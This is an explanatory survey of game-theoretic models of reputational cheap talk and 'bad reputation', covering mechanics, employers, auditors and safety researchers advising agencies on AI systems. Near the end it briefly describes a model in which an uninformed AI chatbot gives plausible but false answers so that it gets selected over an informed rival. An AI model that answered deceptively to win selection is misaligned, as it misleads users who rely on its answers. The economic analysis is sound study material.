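Wolitzky's proof shows that the mechanic cannot keep his customers by doing false tune-ups only occasionally, although Morris's game had equilibria in which an honest adviser reported some of her findings. In the example, a motorist who was certain of the mechanic's honesty would hire him only if he replaced at least a third of the engines that needed it, and a suspicious motorist would require more. So wherever motorists hire him, an honest mechanic must sometimes replace engines, and each replacement at least doubles the odds that he is biased. If there were a highest level of suspicion above zero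 at which motorists would hire him, then just below that level a single replacement would push suspicion past it and end his business. A patient honest mechanic would therefore always do the tune-up, and motorists would have no reason to hire him. Since this rules out every such level, motorists do not hire him if they have any suspicion at all.

The threshold does not depend on μ. If the prior chance of bias were one in a million, it would take 21 replacements in a row, instead of eight, to drive motorists away, and the argument would work backward from the twenty-first car just as it did from the eighth. The argument fails only if motorists are certain that the mechanic is honest.

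Wolitzky notes that the result still holds when the biased mechanic profits from each engine he replaces and cares about future business. Morris's honest adviser was safer when biased advisers were patient, because they imitated her, but the biased mechanic's patience does not protect the honest mechanic.

### When proof of honesty earns nothing

The argument so far assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once he has proved that he is honest. The prospect of this guaranteed work tempts him to do the false tune-up. Without that assumption, there are equilibria in which he gets some work.

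In one of them, the first eight motorists hire the mechanic and nobody does afterwards, whatever repairs he has done. An honest mechanic repairs all eight cars correctly, because a false tune-up can't win him a ninth customer. Even the eighth motorist, who may have seen seven replacements, expects to gain 0.15. Later motorists stay away because they expect him to repair badly, and since none of them hires him, nothing corrects that expectation. This outcome is still better for everyone than no business at all.

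A patient mechanic does not do much better. Averaged over his whole future, eight good repairs are worth about 8 per cent of what permanent business would give him if his discount factor is 0.99, and about 0.8 per cent if it is 0.999. Ely and Välimäki's main theorem shows that as the honest mechanic's discount factor approaches 1, the highest average payoff he can get in any equilibrium falls to zero. This holds for any prior chance of bias above zero, however small.

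In Wolitzky's sketch of the argument, motorists hire the mechanic only if an honest one would be fairly likely to do the right repair, so they stop coming after a fixed number of engine replacements, however patient he is. If a tune-up before that point brought him appreciably more business over the long run, a very patient mechanic would do one whatever the car needed, and motorists would stay away. So a tune-up can't bring him much more business, and even a mechanic everybody knows is honest must go without customers nearly all the time.

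The theorem concerns the mechanic's average payoff, so he could still have a few customers. To conclude that he never has any, we must also assume that proof of honesty always earns him work. Real garages have customers, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be false for them.

### Advice that nobody seeks

The model also applies to warnings if the mechanic is replaced by a researcher who tests AI systems for a series of government agencies, each of which consults her once. A warning corresponds to replacing an engine, and an all-clear to a tune-up. Each agency can see what she told the earlier ones, but cannot tell whether the systems she warned about were dangerous. With the same numbers as before, an honest researcher who has given seven true warnings in a row would give an all-clear to a dangerous eighth system, to show that she does not always warn. The eighth agency foresees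 this and does not ask her, and by the same steps neither does the first.

The adviser's case differs from the mechanic's because he does the repair himself, whereas she only recommends what to do. An agency that could hear her opinion for free and ignore it would lose nothing by asking. For agencies to stop asking, worthless advice must leave them worse off than no advice. The model therefore fits a formal audit better than a phone call, since an agency might have to pay for the audit, delay its decision for months while she works, or be required to follow her verdict.

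Where the bad-reputation model does fit, the outcome differs from the babbling in Morris's game, in which the researcher still speaks but the official ignores her. Everyone in that game gives the all-clear, so an outsider reading the record would find unanimous reassurance that carries no information. When nobody seeks advice, there is no record, and an outsider might suppose that no agency needed advice or that nobody was qualified to give it.

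In Morris's model, the official can still get the truth from the researcher in their last consultation, but the mechanic has no last client to whom she could speak freely. Once clients stop coming, she also can't regain the trust of later ones, because she earns trust only through the advice she gives.

A good reputation protects Morris's adviser, who at a reputation of 95 per cent holds back only if the weight on the future reaches 240. It does not protect the mechanic, who starts at 99 per cent and still loses every customer if the future matters just over three times as much to him as the present job. Morris's adviser risks only one warning before the decision that matters, but over an endless series of clients even the most trusted expert could meet a run of cases that each call for the suspect message. The mechanic's penalty is also harsher, because a motorist with too many doubts does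 not come at all.

### When the client stays and can see the results

In Ely and Välimäki's model, motorists never return, and each cares only about her own car. The same paper shows that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. However, *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) shows that the problem can persist even when an expert and a client deal with each other over many years and the client sees how the expert's work turns out.

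In the bad-reputation model, an employer decides in each period whether to pay for an expert's services. A good expert sometimes has a sound idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which usually fails. A bad expert has only worthless ideas, which never succeed. The expert decides whether to act on an idea, and everybody sees the result. The employer gains from successes and loses from failures, and risky ideas produce a loss on average. The expert wants only to stay employed.

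Employers can have trouble telling good experts from bad ones, even though one success proves that an expert is good. When an employer's patience is nearly exhausted, a good expert will lose the job unless she produces a success now. If she has only a risky idea, she tries it, because failing leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. A bad expert also acts, to look like a good one having bad luck. The employer bears the losses from both. If those expected losses outweigh the value of finding a good expert, the employer will not offer a last chance. The chance before it then becomes the last one, and the same problem arises there, so the relationship unravels much as the mechanic's business does.

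A numerical example shows how severe this can be. Suppose a good expert has a sound idea in 20 per cent of periods and a risky one in 40 per cent, and one risky idea in ten succeeds. The employer gains 1 from a success, loses 2 from a failure, pays 0.05 for each period of employment, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the employer knows the expert is good, the expert can safely act only on sound ideas, and the employer gains an average of 0.15 a period, worth 1.5 in total after discounting.

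An employer with any doubt that the expert is good must weigh the expected gain from giving a last chance against the expected loss. A good expert who tries everything except worthless ideas succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Each success is worth 1 immediately and 1.35 in discounted future gains, so the expected gain is 0.56. The same expert fails 36 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.72. The employer would therefore lose by offering the chance even if almost certain that the expert was good. Deb and colleagues' theorem implies that the employer never hires anyone, so the slightest doubt reduces the value of the relationship from 1.5 to zero.

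The theorem assumes that an employer does not permanently drop an expert the moment she proves her worth. This is a weaker version of the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved honest. The result depends on the employer's patience but not the expert's, whereas the mechanic's business fails only if he is patient enough. In the example, an employer with a discount factor above about 0.94 would value a good expert enough to put up with the gambling.

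Bonuses do not solve the problem. A bonus for success gives the expert even more reason to gamble, and an employer who is about to end the relationship has no reason to honour a promise to pay her after a failure. Requiring the expert to reimburse the employer for failures would work, because she would then stop trying risky ideas.

Deb and colleagues also found that the relationship can survive if both sides expect it to end at a certain point, even if the expert has proved to be good. An expert who cannot extend her employment by producing a success has no reason to gamble for one, which is also why eight motorists could hire the mechanic. Deb and colleagues use this logic to defend term limits for politicians. In their model, term limits improve policy because they remove even leaders who have shown that they are good at the job, which is what people often criticise them for. A commitment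 by the client can also help. A publisher whose readers have paid for long subscriptions does not have to win every click, and researchers with permanent jobs at a firm have less to prove than consultants on short contracts.

The later model changes both the conditions for the error and its direction. The mechanic's customers doubt his motives, so an honest mechanic avoids the repair that a biased one would do, even when the car needs it. In the later model, the employer doubts the expert's ability, so a good expert takes long shots, because a bad expert cannot produce a success. Similarly, a safety researcher whose clients will keep her on only if she discovers something would announce dangers on thin evidence. She would then give too many warnings, while a researcher whom clients suspected of always warning would give too few.

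## Which assumptions do these results depend on?

Some of the two models' assumptions are essential to their results, such as the adviser's inability to prove what she knew. Others matter less than one might expect. For example, an expert's business may still fail even if clients can see how the expert's work turned out.

### Evidence that is certain, or that others can check

In Morris's game, the researcher's evidence is sometimes wrong. Morris points out that if the evidence were always right, there would be an equilibrium in which both kinds of adviser told the truth, provided they cared enough about the second decision. The official would conclude that anyone whose message proved false was biased. A true warning would therefore not damage an honest researcher's reputation, but a false all-clear would destroy it. Morris's formulas imply that a biased researcher with a starting reputation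 of 80 per cent would need a future weight above 3 to tell the truth. An honest one would tell the truth whatever her future weight.

Even a very small error rate brings the problem back. An honest researcher will occasionally miss a danger, which a biased one who always warns never does, so missing a danger is again proof of honesty. With 99 per cent accuracy, an honest researcher prefers to hold back once her future weight passes about 64, compared with 34 at 75 per cent accuracy.

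Letting the researcher prove what evidence she had does more to keep her honest than making that evidence more accurate. If she can show, after the decision, what she knew when she gave her advice, the official can compare her message with her evidence instead of with the outcome. He can then tell an honest mistake from a deliberately false all-clear. Morris notes that a concern for reputation would then enforce the truth. By his formulas, a biased researcher again needs a future weight of only 3 to report honestly, however noisy her evidence is.

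### What the biased adviser wants

The biased adviser in Morris's game wants one decision whatever the facts. In the earlier models by Sobel and by Benabou and Laroque, the dishonest adviser wants the wrong decision, which means banning safe models and freely releasing dangerous ones. This adviser gives both false warnings and false assurances, so neither message is suspect in itself.

Suppose the evidence is 75 per cent accurate, the speaker starts with a reputation of 80 per cent, and a saboteur always reverses the evidence. A correct message, whether a warning or an all-clear, raises the speaker's reputation to 92 per cent, and an incorrect one lowers it to 57 per cent. An honest researcher who finds danger therefore improves her reputation, on average, by saying so. Morris concludes that an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth always exists in this case. The results of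 the two earlier papers would therefore still hold if their honest advisers also cared about reputation.

The biased adviser may be acting in good faith. Morris points out that the same payoffs could describe someone who wants the right decision but was certain from the start that the danger was real. Such a person's warnings are sincere but carry no information, and they cast as much doubt on an honest colleague's warnings as a lobbyist's would.

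### Suspicion from both sides

An official may suspect some advisers of always warning and others of always reassuring. Morris finds that if the two biases are equally common, there is always an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth.

Suppose that 60 per cent of researchers are honest and are right 75 per cent of the time, while 20 per cent always warn and 20 per cent always reassure. Of every 100 researchers consulted about a dangerous model, 45 honest ones and the 20 who always warn will give a warning, so a correct warning raises the speaker's reputation for honesty from 60 to 69 per cent. If instead 35 per cent always warn and only 5 per cent always reassure, 35 of the 80 correct warnings come from those who always warn, and a correct warning lowers the speaker's reputation to 56 per cent.

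Morris does not work out the cases in between, but Bayes's rule gives a simple test. Let b be the share of constant warners among biased advisers. After a correct warning, the speaker's reputation is

λγ / [λγ + (1 − λ)b]

When a model is dangerous, honest advisers warn with probability γ and biased advisers, taken as a group, warn with probability b. A correct warning counts in favour of whichever group gives it more often, so it raises the speaker's reputation above λ only if b is less than γ. If γ is 75 per cent, a correct warning helps the speaker only if fewer than three-quarters of biased advisers always warn, however many biased advisers there are.

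Passing this test does not guarantee that a researcher gains by being honest, because she will compare the effect of a warning with that of a false all-clear. The next table shows both, again with 60 per cent of researchers honest. Its last two columns give the average reputation an honest researcher can expect after finding danger, allowing for the chance that her evidence is wrong.

| Always warn | Always reassure | Reputation after a correct warning | Reputation after missing a danger | Average if she reports the danger | Average if she hides it |
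|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 43% | 63% | 49% |
| 28% | 12% | 62% | 56% | 55% | 61% |
| 35% | 5% | 56% | 75% | 50% | 79% |
| 40% | 0% | 53% | 100% | 47% | 100% |

With 28 per cent constant warners, a correct warning slightly raises the honest adviser's reputation, but she can expect a better reputation if she hides what she found. On these numbers, reporting danger is better for her reputation only if constant warners make up less than about 64 per cent of biased advisers. Above that share, she has some reason to hold back, though she may still report the danger because she cares about the present decision.

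Morris warns that the good result for evenly balanced biases depends heavily on having only two possible findings. With more, he expects messages to cluster in the middle. Suppose that an honest researcher is equally likely to find low, medium or high danger, and that 20 per cent of researchers always report "high" and 20 per cent always report "low". If the honest researchers report truthfully, 20 out of every 100 researchers are honest ones reporting each level. Half of the 40 researchers who report "high" are then biased, as are half of the 40 who report "low", but everyone who reports "medium" is honest. An honest researcher who has found high or low danger can therefore avoid suspicion by reporting "medium". The official would then hear too many moderate reports and could not tell which came from researchers with extreme findings.

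### An adviser who dislikes lying

Morris's honest adviser has less reason to avoid lying as the official comes to trust all-clears less. An adviser who values truth for its own sake has a reason not to lie that does not depend on what the official believes. Even if he ignored her completely, she would still report what she found, because she would have no reason to lie. Morris concludes that such an adviser is more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one. However, her dislike of lying has to be strong enough, and a mild dislike might not outweigh the loss of her career if a warning would end it.

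### A listener who can make promises

Morris says that an official who could promise to reward accurate advice, or commit in advance to how he would respond to each message, would generally do so.

A modest reward for correct advice might be enough to make an honest adviser tell the truth. Take an honest researcher with a reputation of 80 per cent and a future weight of 50, who would rather hold back a warning when biased advisers always warn. On a scale where a completely wrong decision lowers her payoff by 1, she gains about 0.12 by giving an all-clear instead of a warning. Her evidence of danger is right three times in four, so a warning is 50 percentage points more likely to prove correct than an all-clear. She would therefore tell the truth if a bonus for correct advice were worth more than about 0.24 to her.

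The official might also do better by promising to ignore the first consultation during the second. Morris distinguishes three effects of letting the first influence the second. Biased advisers may behave better to protect their reputations (the discipline effect), the official learns something about the adviser (the sorting effect), and honest advisers may withhold the truth (the political correctness effect). Any of the three can outweigh the others.

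In the running example, the official's expected loss on the first decision is 0.208 if honest advisers speak freely and biased ones always warn, and 0.25 if everyone babbles. If honest advisers would speak freely anyway, he should remember what they said, because this lowers his expected loss on the second decision from 0.208 to 0.206. If the fear of being remembered would make them babble, he should forget, because he would learn nothing from babbling about the first decision or about his advisers. He may find it hard to keep a promise to forget, but the result is the same if a new official takes over without access to the record.

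Morris thinks his assumptions fit public debate best, since the audience there usually has no other relationship with the expert. They can also fit continuing relationships, such as that between journal editors and referees. Editors seldom pay referees for being right or tell them in advance how they will use a report.

### What makes a reputation bad

Ely and Välimäki's result might seem to depend on details of the motor trade. Ely and colleagues looked for the features that produce it and found that it holds in any game with the following properties:

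- Clients can stay away, and if they do, nobody learns how the expert would have behaved.
- Clients come only if they think good conduct is likely enough, but good conduct sometimes produces the same sign as bad conduct.
- The expert can make that sign less likely by doing something that clients would not want.
- Losing clients is the worst thing that they can do to the expert, or else the expert's work can produce only two visible signs.
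- Few experts are committed to good conduct regardless of their reputation.

For the mechanic, good conduct is doing the repair the car needs, the bad sign is a replaced engine, and the temptation is to give every car a tune-up. When all these conditions hold, a sufficiently patient expert gets little more in any equilibrium than he would with no clients.

The expert can be someone other than an adviser, such as a teacher. In an example from Ely and colleagues, a teacher can teach well or badly and can either collect student evaluations honestly or manipulate them. In their 2004 draft, a well-taught class still gives a poor evaluation one time in ten. A teacher who fears one more poor evaluation is tempted to manipulate the results. A teacher who plans to do so has no reason to teach well, so students who foresee this stay away.

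The draft also shows how the bad-reputation effect can fail when the expert prepares advice before clients arrive. If clients suspect a stockbroker of always saying that times are good, an honest broker is tempted to announce bad times falsely. But the conditions for a bad reputation no longer hold if making a persuasive case for bad times takes more work than writing an honest report.

These results can also fail if clients can punish an expert more severely than by leaving. Ely and colleagues construct a game in which faking good conduct leaves a trace half the time, and clients who see the trace impose such a punishment. An honest expert then accepts the risk of looking biased, because the penalty for faking is worse. Some honest experts lose their clients through bad luck, but others keep them permanently.

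### Why seeing the results may not help

Ely and colleagues show that the bad reputation effect persists for an honest mechanic even if motorists have information about whether the cars he repaired ran afterwards, as long as that information is at least slightly imperfect.

Suppose a mechanic's diagnosis is right 95 per cent of the time and everyone can see whether each repaired car works. An honest mechanic fits a new engine that works in 47.5 per cent of his jobs. A biased one does so in 50 per cent, because half of all cars need an engine. A successful replacement still raises the odds that a mechanic is biased, but only by about 5 per cent instead of doubling them. A failed replacement raises them twentyfold.

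If motorists start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is biased, it would now take 100 successful replacements in a row, or two failures, to drive them away. But the argument still works backward from the critical customer, when one more replacement would drive motorists away. An honest mechanic can keep his business at that point by doing a tune-up. Even if the car then breaks down, he has shown that he doesn't always replace engines.

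This version is harder to believe as a prediction because a motorist would have to reason back from the hundredth repair instead of the eighth. Ely and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem limits the expert's payoff only very weakly when clients can observe his conduct almost perfectly. If the diagnosis and the information about results were both perfect, the problem would disappear, as it does in Morris's game when the adviser's evidence is never wrong. Both kinds of mechanic would then fit working engines equally often, so a successful replacement would not count against either of them.

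### Why seeing the conduct does help

An honest expert is safe from the bad-reputation problem if clients can observe his conduct. A mechanic's conduct here means his whole rule for choosing a repair, including what he would have done if the car had needed the other one. Ely and colleagues prove that a game in which clients see this rule whenever they hire the expert never meets their conditions for bad reputation. Honest conduct cannot then produce a sign of bias, and an honest mechanic can prove he is honest by doing his job properly once.

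Motorists would learn nearly as much from seeing the true diagnosis alongside each repair. A biased mechanic would expose himself the first time he replaced an engine he had diagnosed as needing a tune-up, and a replacement that matched the diagnosis would not count against any mechanic. This is like an adviser being able to prove afterwards what evidence she had. In both cases, it helps to have a record of what the expert knew when choosing, and a record of results does not provide that information.

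The case is harder when good conduct is unpredictable. Ely and colleagues imagine a corporation that hires an auditor to inspect either its East or West division. It wants an auditor who might inspect either, and would not hire one who always inspected East. An honest auditor can show that he does not always inspect East by choosing West more often, but if he always chose West, the corporation would not want him either.

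The auditor's position resembles the mechanic's, but the auditor can keep his client. In a similar game in the 2004 draft, the client hires the expert as long as the chance of each of two actions is between one quarter and three quarters. While the client's suspicion is below one quarter, the honest expert can choose the suspect action often enough to keep its overall probability at three quarters. Each time the client sees that action, the probability of bias rises by a third, so it is at most one third when it first passes one quarter. The honest expert can then prove he is unbiased by choosing the other action with certainty. The client is still willing to hire him, because a biased expert might choose the suspect action. Unlike the mechanic's false tune-up, this proof of honesty does not make the client regret hiring him.

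Ely and colleagues also consider a mechanic who can give his customer money as well as a repair. With u = 1 and w = 2, a motorist loses 0.5 on average from a repair that ignores what the car needs, so she would come in for a gift of more than 0.5 whatever he did to the car. The biased mechanic never gives gifts, so an honest one can prove himself by giving one to the first customer, and all later motorists will trust him. A gift too small to attract her changes nothing. This result assumes that the biased mechanic follows a fixed rule, and one who profited from future business might be willing to copy the gift.

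### How many experts must be committed to honesty?

Ely and colleagues add a third kind of mechanic, who always does the right repair and never considers his reputation. If enough mechanics are like this, motorists will come no matter what they expect from the rest.

Wolitzky calculates the share of mechanics, η, who must be committed to honesty for motorists to come. Suppose the other mechanics choose repairs without regard to what the car needs. If the right repair brings a gain of u = 1 and the wrong one a loss of w = 2, a motorist gains 1 from a committed mechanic and loses 0.5 on average from any other. She comes if η − 0.5(1 − η) is at least zero, so η must be at least one third. In general, the minimum share is (w − u) / (w + u), which rises as wrong repairs become more harmful.

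Above one third, the ordinary honest mechanic is safe as well. He can give the first car a tune-up regardless of what it needs, which shows that he is not biased, and then repair every later car correctly. The first motorist may get the wrong repair, but she comes anyway because she thinks it likely enough that he is committed to honesty.

Small numbers of mechanics committed to honesty do not help much. Applied to this example, Ely and colleagues' condition implies that if 1 per cent of mechanics always replace engines, a very patient honest mechanic still does almost no business when up to about 0.6 per cent are committed to honesty. If only one in a million always replaces engines, his business collapses even when committed mechanics are nearly eight times as common as those who do. This ratio grows without limit as both groups become rarer. Ely and colleagues' theorem does not settle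 what happens between these levels and one third.

Wolitzky explains that the few committed mechanics, who always do the right repair, make little difference because they don't change the ordinary honest mechanic's incentives. He still has a reason to do the wrong repair when one more engine replacement would ruin him.

### Clients who come back

The losses in Ely and Välimäki's model are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives, partly because a returning customer has a reason to risk a bad repair to learn whether the mechanic is honest. A motorist who visits only once has no reason to take that risk, since only later motorists would benefit from the information.

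Suppose a taxi firm with a discount factor of 0.9 sends all its cars to one garage. It expects an honest mechanic to give the first car a tune-up whatever it needs, and a biased one to replace the engine. The firm loses 0.5 on average on that car but learns which kind of mechanic it has. If he is honest, he no longer has to prove it, so he can repair the later cars correctly, which is worth 9 in total to the firm. With a 99 per cent chance that he is honest, the firm expects to gain about 8.4 overall, and it would still hire him if the chance were only 6 per cent. A one-time motorist faces the same loss of 0.5 but gets none of the later benefit.

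The problem persists even with returning clients when learning about an expert requires large losses. In Deb and colleagues' model of the employer and the expert with risky ideas, a patient employer could accept losses for a while and slowly learn about the expert. They prove that these losses eventually outweigh the value of the information, so the relationship still breaks down. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a recommender who may or may not have real expertise. If a recommender without expertise cares enough about reputation, the market can break down completely, even though the consumer is long-lived.

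### Clients who forget

The mechanic's record keeps hurting him because every motorist can see all of it. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, asked what happens if motorists see only recent jobs. When they see very few, a bad record never changes their decision. With the numbers used here, a motorist who sees only the last seven jobs always hires the mechanic, since even seven replaced engines put the chance of bias at only 56 per cent. An honest mechanic then gains nothing from a false tune-up and repairs every car correctly. But biased mechanics keep their customers too, so the record doesn't help motorists avoid them.

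A long but limited memory does not help either, because of what Sperisen calls an echo. Some motorists see too many replaced engines and stay away. Later motorists see that nobody hired the mechanic and stay away too, so he can remain without customers even after the original repairs are too old for motorists to see. Sperisen found no intermediate length of memory that gave motorists useful information without also tempting the mechanic to do false tune-ups.

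Fading memory works better. If each motorist sees a random sample of past jobs, with older ones less likely to appear, she can learn something useful while the chance of an echo stays limited. Sperisen suggests that review websites could show ratings this way. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, which studies the same game, reports that if memory fades faster than a certain threshold, the mechanic always does what is best for the present customer. That threshold is fairly easy to meet, so word of mouth may often fade too fast to affect an expert's behaviour at all.

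These findings concern clients whose memory limits are set from outside. Monte (2006), in *Reputation and Bounded Memory*, studied a listener in a repeated cheap-talk game who knows that he is forgetful and decides what to remember. He can sometimes make the best use of his limited memory by rarely revising his opinion of the speaker. A single warning would then often leave the adviser's reputation unchanged, which should give her less reason to withhold the warning.

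Which records are best to erase depends on why clients distrust the expert. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's *Memory and Markets* studied sellers whose quality changes over time. It found that when average quality is low, unlimited records always destroy the market, and deleting some of them can keep it going. Buyers and sellers did best when good records disappeared quickly and bad ones lasted longer, though not for ever. That policy suits a market where a bad record is evidence of poor quality. But the honest mechanic gets the same bad record by doing his job well, so keeping it longer would give him more reason to avoid the right repair.

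## How does fear of seeming biased differ from fear of seeming wrong?

The official in Morris's game never doubts the researcher's competence. A real official might, and a researcher who worries about looking incompetent has another reason to keep a true warning to herself. She will avoid any answer that is likely to look like a mistake, whether or not that answer is the warning.

### When danger is rare

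Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert who has no agenda or stake in the decision and wants only to seem well informed. The accuracy of her evidence depends on her ability, which neither she nor the listener knows. After she sends a message, the listener learns the truth and revises his opinion of her ability.

Suppose able researchers' evidence is right 90 per cent of the time and less able researchers' 60 per cent of the time. The official thinks this researcher is equally likely to be either, so he expects her evidence to be right 75 per cent of the time. If he believes she reports it truthfully, a correct message raises the chance that she is able from 50 to 60 per cent, and an incorrect one lowers it to 20 per cent. Unlike in Morris's game, her reputation doesn't depend on whether the message was a warning or an all-clear.

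Now suppose that only 10 per cent of AI systems are dangerous. In 1,000 tests, she would find danger in 75 of the 100 dangerous systems and, by mistake, in 225 of the 900 safe ones. So when she finds danger, the system still has a 75 per cent chance of being safe. She can expect a reputation for competence of 30 per cent if she warns and 50 per cent if she gives the all-clear, so she gives the all-clear. A researcher who had found nothing would also give the all-clear, so the official learns nothing. Her evidence would have raised his estimate of the danger from 10 to 25 per cent, which might have been enough to justify more tests.

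With these numbers, Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition for truth-telling is met only when the initial chance of danger is between 25 and 75 per cent. Outside that range, one researcher's evidence is too weak to overturn the expected answer, so everyone gives that answer. If 90 per cent of systems were dangerous, a researcher who feared seeming wrong would warn even after finding nothing, while one who feared seeming biased would still have a reason to give the all-clear. Both fears therefore discourage warnings when danger is unlikely, but they push in opposite directions when it is likely.

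Morris compared the two fears in his 1997 draft. A good adviser who might be mistaken for an honest but ignorant one is tempted to lie only if her evidence is very surprising. His example is a competent scientist who sees something extraordinary in her laboratory. Poor scientists see extraordinary things more often, so she may publish some conservative findings before she reports what she saw.

An expert who knows she is able has more reason to speak. In the example, an able researcher who found danger would put its probability at 50 per cent instead of 25. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when listeners treat reports as raw evidence, experts who know their own ability still shift their reports towards the expected answer, though abler experts shift them less. When listeners treat reports as the expert's overall judgement, experts instead exaggerate to seem able, because abler people tend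 to reach more extreme conclusions.

### Why only the direction gets through

Experts usually have more to report than a yes or a no. Suppose the official expects a system to score 50 on a danger scale from 0 to 100, and the researcher's tests point to 80. She knows her tests are imperfect, so her best guess is 65. If the official believed whatever she told him about her tests, she would claim they had pointed to 65, because she would look more accurate if her reported result was closer to the truth. Once he understood this, he would read 65 as 80, and she would have a reason to lower her report again.

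Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence can vary continuously, experts will not report it exactly, for almost any prior expectation and almost any way of valuing reputation. In an example like this one, the researcher can still convey some information by saying only whether her tests point above or below 50. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) analysed a type of evidence that varies in strength and found that experts never send more than two different messages. The official can learn the direction of the evidence but not its strength, so a researcher whose tests point to 95 gives the same report as one whose tests point to 55.

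The listener allows for the shading in experts' advice, so experts who value reputation in proportion to his belief in their ability get the same average payoff as they would under full honesty.

### Agreeing with the previous expert

The expected answer may come from another expert. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy earlier investment decisions and ignore their own information to protect their reputations in the labour market. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers receive informative evidence and dumb ones receive noise, but managers don't know which kind they are.

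Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they all see part of the same truth. Disagreeing with the previous manager therefore makes a manager look less smart. A manager who agrees and turns out to be wrong can share the blame, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that experts copy each other even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and consults several researchers in public, each with evidence that is 75 per cent accurate. The first gives an all-clear, which lowers the chance of danger to 18 per cent. The second has found evidence of danger, which raises her own estimate back to 40 per cent. If he had consulted her alone, she would have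 warned him, but now she thinks the system is more likely to be safe, so an all-clear gives her a better chance of looking competent.

Everyone can see that she would have given the all-clear whatever her tests showed, so the next researcher faces the same 18 per cent and also gives the all-clear. A unanimous panel may therefore be relying on one researcher's tests. Morris's advisers can all agree only when they reassure, whereas here all the later researchers would have warned if the first two had both warned.

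### Advice that nobody can prove wrong

In these models, events can refute an all-clear as easily as a warning. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* describes a case in which events can't refute a safe recommendation. An expert has private evidence about a risky project and recommends either the project or a safe option. The client always follows safe advice, and follows risky advice more often if the expert has a better reputation. If the project goes ahead, everyone sees whether it succeeds and revises their opinion of the expert. If the project doesn't go ahead, they learn nothing and the expert's reputation stays the same.

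Without a bonus for success, the expert recommends the project only if she thinks its probability of success is at least L / (G + L), where G is what she gains from a success and L is what she loses from a failure. If she would lose three times as much from a failure as she would gain from a success, she must be at least 75 per cent sure. The paper's main result is that highly regarded experts need to be surer before they recommend a project, provided that L rises relative to G as reputation rises.

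Bayes's rule can produce this pattern. Suppose able experts' risky projects succeed 90 per cent of the time and less able experts' 60 per cent. An expert thought 50 per cent likely to be able gains 10 percentage points of reputation from a success and loses 30 from a failure. One thought 90 per cent likely to be able gains about 3 and loses about 21, and so must be about 87 per cent sure of success before taking the risk. The paper shows that the pattern can reverse if successes reveal more about highly regarded experts.

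The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* makes the opposite prediction, that decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to follow the herd, because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome hurts them less. A good reputation also makes Morris's honest adviser more willing to warn. Caution among senior experts would therefore suggest a fear of seeming wrong, while boldness would be consistent with either fear.

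How the risky-project model applies to warnings depends on what each message leads to. If a warning blocks a system's release, nobody finds out whether the release would have done harm. The warning is then the safe recommendation, and a researcher who fears looking incompetent may warn too readily. If a warning instead triggers a public investigation that could find nothing, the warning is the risky recommendation.

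An expert who never takes a risk also gives up the chance of being proved right. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who can release or withhold a certificate that clients need before they can start a project. She also earns a steady income from routine work, and the amount depends on her reputation. If effort becomes easier for clients, they work harder, so a failure is harder to blame on poor execution. This risk may lead the expert to withhold every certificate, even though the projects have become more valuable. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this can happen but don't claim that it usually does. Regular public reports on her routine work would eventually reveal her ability, but clients could still lose out in the meantime.

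### When the listener chooses between two speakers

Fear of seeming wrong does not necessarily silence an expert who has a rival. In Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge hears two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, and must select one. Both speakers want to be selected, and the judge wants to select the expert.

Suppose the official is the judge, and the truth is a danger level from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. His own rough reading is off by at most 25 points, so he can rule out any report further than that from his reading. If he can rule out one of the two reports, he knows the other came from the expert. Otherwise he can't tell who the expert is. If he chose by coin toss in that case, the quack would do best to report 50, the level the official is least likely to rule out.

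In the equilibrium that is best for the official, he breaks such ties in favour of the more extreme report. This makes up for the greater chance that he will rule out an extreme report, so the quack has no reason to prefer moderate ones and picks a level at random. The expert tells the truth because a false report would only risk contradicting the official's reading. With these numbers, the official identifies the expert with certainty 58 per cent of the time and selects the right speaker 79 per cent of the time.

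Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference from Ottaviani and Sørensen's result to the judge's active choice. When an expert's payoff depends directly on the listener's opinion of her ability, equally credible experts get the same reward. But a judge who must choose between two equally credible speakers can decide which kind of report to favour. Their result requires the judge to have some information of his own, and there are other equilibria, including babbling, in which reports convey no information.

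The main application is to people who compare answers from two AI chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed. In the model, that chatbot answers truthfully, and the other gives all the plausible but false answers.

Favouring extreme reports to settle ties would be a mistake if the official suspected bias instead of ignorance, because a zealot who always reported 100 would win most of them.

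### When reputation favours the offensive message

With three consultations instead of two, honest advisers may send the suspect message even when they know it is false. Chen and Ishida call this anti-political correctness.

In one equilibrium, every honest adviser warns in the first consultation, even about a safe system, to set herself apart from biased advisers who give all-clears to pass as compulsive truth-tellers. If her warning is false, the official learns nothing from her in the second consultation. By the third, he is more confident that she is honest and gives her advice more weight.

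Chen and Ishida prove that this equilibrium exists if the third consultation matters enough to the honest adviser and compulsive truth-tellers are common enough. They also assume that the value of responding correctly to a real danger has no upper limit. These conditions are demanding, so the result is better evidence that such behaviour is possible than that it is common. Still, it means a listener can't treat an offensive opinion as proof of sincerity.

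The official may even benefit, because he learns early which advisers to trust, although he loses the information in the first message. In one of Chen and Ishida's examples, he is better off when he cares almost only about the third decision and the biased adviser cares much more about the second decision than the third.

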